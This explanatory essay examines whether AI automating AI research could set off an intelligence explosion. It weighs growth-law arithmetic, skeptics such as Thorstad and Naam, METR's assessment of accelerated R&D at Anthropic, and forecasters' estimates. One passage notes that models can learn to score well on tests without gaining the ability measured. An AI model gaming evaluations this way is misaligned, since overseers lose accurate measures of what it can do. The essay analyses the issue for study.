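| Doubling of *A* | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
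|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 11 months | 16 months |
| 5th | 9 months | 3 years |
| 10th | 6 months | 12 years |
| All ten | 7.5 years | 47 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. When β is 0.5, the waits between doublings shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years. Efficiency can't keep doubling forever, because any task takes some minimum amount of computing, but the loop could run for a long time before it got near that minimum.

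Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research effort, meaning how much improvement a given increase in effort produces after allowing for problems getting harder. In the faster case the returns are 1.2, so doubling the effort eventually produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency. In the slower case they are 0.6. The loop speeds up only if the returns are above 1. By the earlier estimates, they are about 5 for computer chips and about 0.4 for the American economy, so it matters a great deal whether AI software is more like chips or the economy.

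### Experiments need chips

AI researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but they do have to test their ideas, usually by training a model, and that takes chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in software is proportional to

$$\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{computing power}^{0.45}$$

We can replace *S* in the growth law with this mixture. If labour grows with *A* but the number of chips stays fixed, extra efficiency adds only 55% as much as before, so λ falls from 0.6 to 0.33. With β at 0.5, each doubling of *A* then cuts the growth rate by 11% instead of raising it by 7%, so a shortage of chips could be enough to make growth slow down rather than accelerate.

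This may be too pessimistic, because more efficient software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If each test needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many tests, and λ goes back to 0.6. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that many new methods emerge only when developers train models on a larger scale. In that case, tests on small models wouldn't find them.

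Another limit is how long each round of AI improvement takes. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth can head towards infinity on a particular date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose that training a successor always takes at least three months. If each model is twice as good as the last, AI improves at most 16-fold a year. If each model brings a bigger jump than the one before, growth could be faster than exponential, but it still wouldn't reach infinity in a finite time. The paper therefore treats this kind of runaway growth as harder to reach than recent economic models suggest.

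### Thorstad's fishing pond

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad is willing to suppose that machines could approach human intelligence, but he disputes that they would then quickly become far more intelligent than humans.

Growing a thousandfold takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even with a doubling every two years. Most people who predict an intelligence explosion therefore assume a faster kind of growth. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18.

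Thorstad thinks such claims need extraordinary evidence, partly because rapid growth often levels off. He mentions a 1960 model that fitted world population growth well and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. The paper gave the date as 13 November, when the population was a little over eight billion.

He also compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish near the surface are easy to catch and the rest are deeper and warier. He says machines may be better than people at handling large amounts of knowledge, but discoveries get harder to find no matter who is looking. Even a small fall in research productivity becomes a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

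The pond analogy is a good argument that β is above zero, which most people who expect an explosion accept. It doesn't show that β is larger than λ. In a self-improving loop, each catch adds more anglers, and in the faster column of the table the time between catches keeps shrinking even though each fish is harder to catch.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, which applies Amdahl's law to algorithms, has a similar gap. If the steps that take a tenth of the time can't go faster, the whole process can run at most ten times as fast. That is a strong objection to an infinite speed-up, but a tenfold one would still change AI research enormously. He was right in 2022 that hardly any evidence existed, but AI companies have since started to measure how much their own models help them.

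### Naam's estimate of the loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that, on the best current data, the loop of AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself.

A loop sustains itself when each improvement enables another of the same size. If the loop is five times too weak, each improvement enables one only a fifth as large. For example, if researchers make a model 10% better, the better model adds another 2%, which adds 0.4%, and so on, for a total of about 12.5%. If the loop is ten times too weak, the total is about 11%. AI would still help build AI, but nearly all the progress would depend on what people add, such as more chips and researchers.

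Naam's figure corresponds to returns to research effort of 0.1 to 0.2 in the growth law, far below the 0.6 in the slower column. He argues that real AI research is harder than the benchmarks that models do well on, that high benchmark scores bring sharply diminishing returns in practice, and that developers have needed exponentially more resources just to maintain the pace of progress. Better AI may be needed merely to keep progress from slowing.

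Heavy use of AI in research therefore doesn't by itself show that the loop is strong. If problems became twice as hard in a year and AI doubled the research effort, AI would be doing half the work, but progress would be no faster than before.

An estimate like this depends on how progress is measured, though. The same year's work might double a model's efficiency and add a few points to a test score, and there is no agreed way to convert between the two. Naam says that better data are needed and that he could be underestimating AI, as many forecasters have. He also expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology, so he disagrees with the believers about whether progress will run away.

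Part of Naam's case, published on 27 September 2026, was that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. The clearest evidence of a faster pace came out less than six weeks later.

### Three years of progress in one

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled the feedback loop in 2025 for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Their model starts when AI can do all the work of AI research, and it keeps the number of chips fixed. The result depends mainly on how much full automation initially speeds up research, the returns to research effort, and how far software can improve. They estimate a roughly 60% chance that three years' worth of AI progress would happen within one year.

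That result doesn't require a loop that speeds up for ever. Suppose full automation makes research ten times as fast at the start, and β is 1, as in the slower column of the table. The first doubling of efficiency then takes five weeks instead of a year. Each later doubling takes longer than the one before, but the first five still take only 11 months, compared with five years at the old pace. The next five take nearly four years, so by then most of the speed-up is gone.

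The size of the initial boost may therefore matter more than whether the returns are above or below 1, at least for the first year. If the boost is big enough, even a loop that is bound to fade can produce a very large burst of progress.

The model's weakness is that most of its inputs are guesses. AI software has probably improved faster than the number of people working on it has grown, which suggests high returns to research effort. But those people also had far more chips each year, so they weren't responsible for all of the improvement. The most careful estimates of the returns come from narrow areas of computing, such as image recognition and solving logic problems, and some cover only a few years. Nobody has yet seen how research goes when the number of researchers grows tenfold and the number of chips stays the same.

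### What METR found at Anthropic

The best measurement so far comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining unreleased models' results, training compute and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this. They tentatively estimated that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

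The doubling is a rough estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a central estimate of about 1.9 and a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Lorica reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so the pace could be slower on messier work.

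Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is especially hard to judge because Anthropic removed the reasons for it.

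In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, works out what a doubling in the growth rate of AI abilities would imply for software progress. A model's abilities depend on the efficiency of its software and on the computing power used to train it. If each had supplied half of the growth, and only software sped up, the rate of software progress would have to triple for the overall rate to double. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and uses a factor of two to three.

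Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally and that only labour has grown faster than before. Progress then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, as if each could do ten days' work in one. Staff at the company, asked informally, estimated about 12 times.

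If that is right, ten times as much thinking has produced only about twice as much progress, even in a field where people do nearly everything on computers. Economists would expect this where inputs complement each other. But Cotra reached the figure of ten by assuming that experiments matter as much as labour, so the figure can't be evidence that they do. The staff's own estimate is more independent, though people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

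Tadepalli thinks AI contributed less to the acceleration. A company whose researchers suddenly get through more ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips to test those ideas. By Greenblatt's formula, tripling software progress takes about seven times as much labour if computing power for experiments stays the same, but only three times as much if it triples too. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. This argument infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, so figures for how many chips its researchers used would make it much stronger. The argument also matters for the loop, because a company can't keep tripling its chips unless someone keeps building more.

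### Faster or still getting faster?

A one-off doubling of the pace and the start of an explosion look the same at first, because in both cases AI begins to do a useful share of the research and progress speeds up. If the returns to research effort are below 1, the faster pace then fades unless people keep adding chips and staff, but if they are above 1, the pace keeps rising. METR compared a year of faster progress with an earlier period, and a year is too short to show which is happening.

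Davidson separates the loop into three stages to see what the report changes:

- *Better AI does more research work.* Davidson finds this link much stronger than expected, because a moderate rise in ability led to a big rise in the amount of useful labour.
- *More research work adds to total research effort, even without more chips.* The doubling rules out the view that a lack of chips cancels almost all the benefit of extra labour. Chips could still become the bottleneck later.
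- *More research effort produces better AI.* This looks slightly stronger than before, since some of the recent gains came from progress simply being easier than people had thought.

Davidson concludes that an explosion is now more likely but "could go either way". Fully automating AI research would make progress two or three times as fast, even if it never accelerated further.

The second stage also bears on the brain-limit claim. If AI labour caused most of the doubling, a shortage of thinking had been holding AI research back. But the shortage would be more of researchers' time than of their ability, because Anthropic's engineers could have done much of the models' work themselves, given enough years.

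METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the speed of AI research. In early November, Cotra judged that the company had already passed it. Cotra notes that Anthropic wrote that same week in its S-1, the filing for its share sale, only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

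### Counting code and agent workdays

AI companies publish other figures that sound more dramatic but are weaker evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code is only part of research, and a program can be longer without being better. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and it is a big assumption that code quality has not fallen.

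DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. The company also ran more experiments per active experimenter than ever before, though having more chips may explain part of the increase.

Agent workdays measure how much AI a company uses, not how much the company benefits from it. If an agent accomplished as much in a day as a person, research effort would be 4.1 times what people alone supply, and with λ at 0.6, progress would be about 2.3 times as fast. If an agent accomplished a tenth as much, progress would be only about 18% faster. The figure of 3.1 is consistent with either case, or with no gain if people spend the time they save checking the agents' work.

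### Algorithms or chips?

A loop in which AI improves AI through software alone can work only if better algorithms account for much of AI's progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number.

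This supports the case for a strong loop, since a company can improve an algorithm without waiting for a new chip factory. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can train its final model with little computing power after using a great deal of it on the experiments that showed how. We therefore can't tell from the record how fast algorithms would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing, which is the situation Davidson and Houlden modelled.

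Kaplan's article is mainly about how to measure progress. It follows a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies should agree not to pass certain levels of ability until they can understand and monitor their models better. One measure of ability is pretraining loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text. It is easy to compare over time, but it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could make its models much better researchers in that stage without changing the loss.

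### What forecasters make of it

Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030. He explains why in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He thinks AI research resembles mathematics in that a computer can check its results. Besides a model's loss, he suggests measuring how many open problems it can solve, or how quickly it learns a video game it has never seen.

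Patel accepts that today's models are narrow, since one that can solve a Millennium Prize problem can't replace his video editor. But he expects that models that are very good at AI research could achieve as much in a year as the field did between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that the resulting models would be much more general. Improvements in AI tend to help with more than the task they were made for. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, but it also turned out to be good at generating images.

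Cindy Wu replied on X that choosing the measure is most of the work. A model can learn to score well on almost any test without acquiring the ability it was meant to detect, and somebody has to notice and write a better test. Patel answers that some measures, such as loss on unseen text, are very hard to fake. That is true of loss, but his video-game test is closer to the problem Wu describes, because a model might get good at new games and remain bad at new jobs.

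He has a better reply to the worry that AI needs data only people can supply. He and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating artificial examples, which required no expertise outside AI. A machine could presumably do the same. But the study covered only public datasets and the first stage of training, so it provides little evidence about how companies teach models to do a particular job.

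Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In the debate of 27 November that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. The two can reasonably differ because the returns to research effort are very uncertain, and a small change in them moves the date by years.

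### Faster AI research and everything else

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes three predictions that people often confuse: that AI will soon automate AI research and speed it up, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that such systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. The evidence from Anthropic is about the first, and someone could accept it completely and still doubt the third.

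AI is unusually well suited to AI research. Researchers can run many of their experiments in hours, score the results automatically, and copy an improvement to every machine in a data centre. All of this is harder for someone developing a drug or a battery.

To keep income per person growing at 2% a year, American research effort has had to double about every 13 years. If AI made that effort double every year, and machine thinking could replace everything else research needs, the growth law would allow income per person to grow about 26% a year. But if laboratories are a weak link and their number doesn't grow, the extra thinking would soon add almost nothing, even if the AI loop were just as strong.

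The rest of the economy can hold back the loop too. AI models run on chips from factories that take years to build, in data centres that need power stations. A superintelligence might design a better chip in an afternoon, but the manufacturer would still have to buy and install the machines and find out why the first batches don't work.
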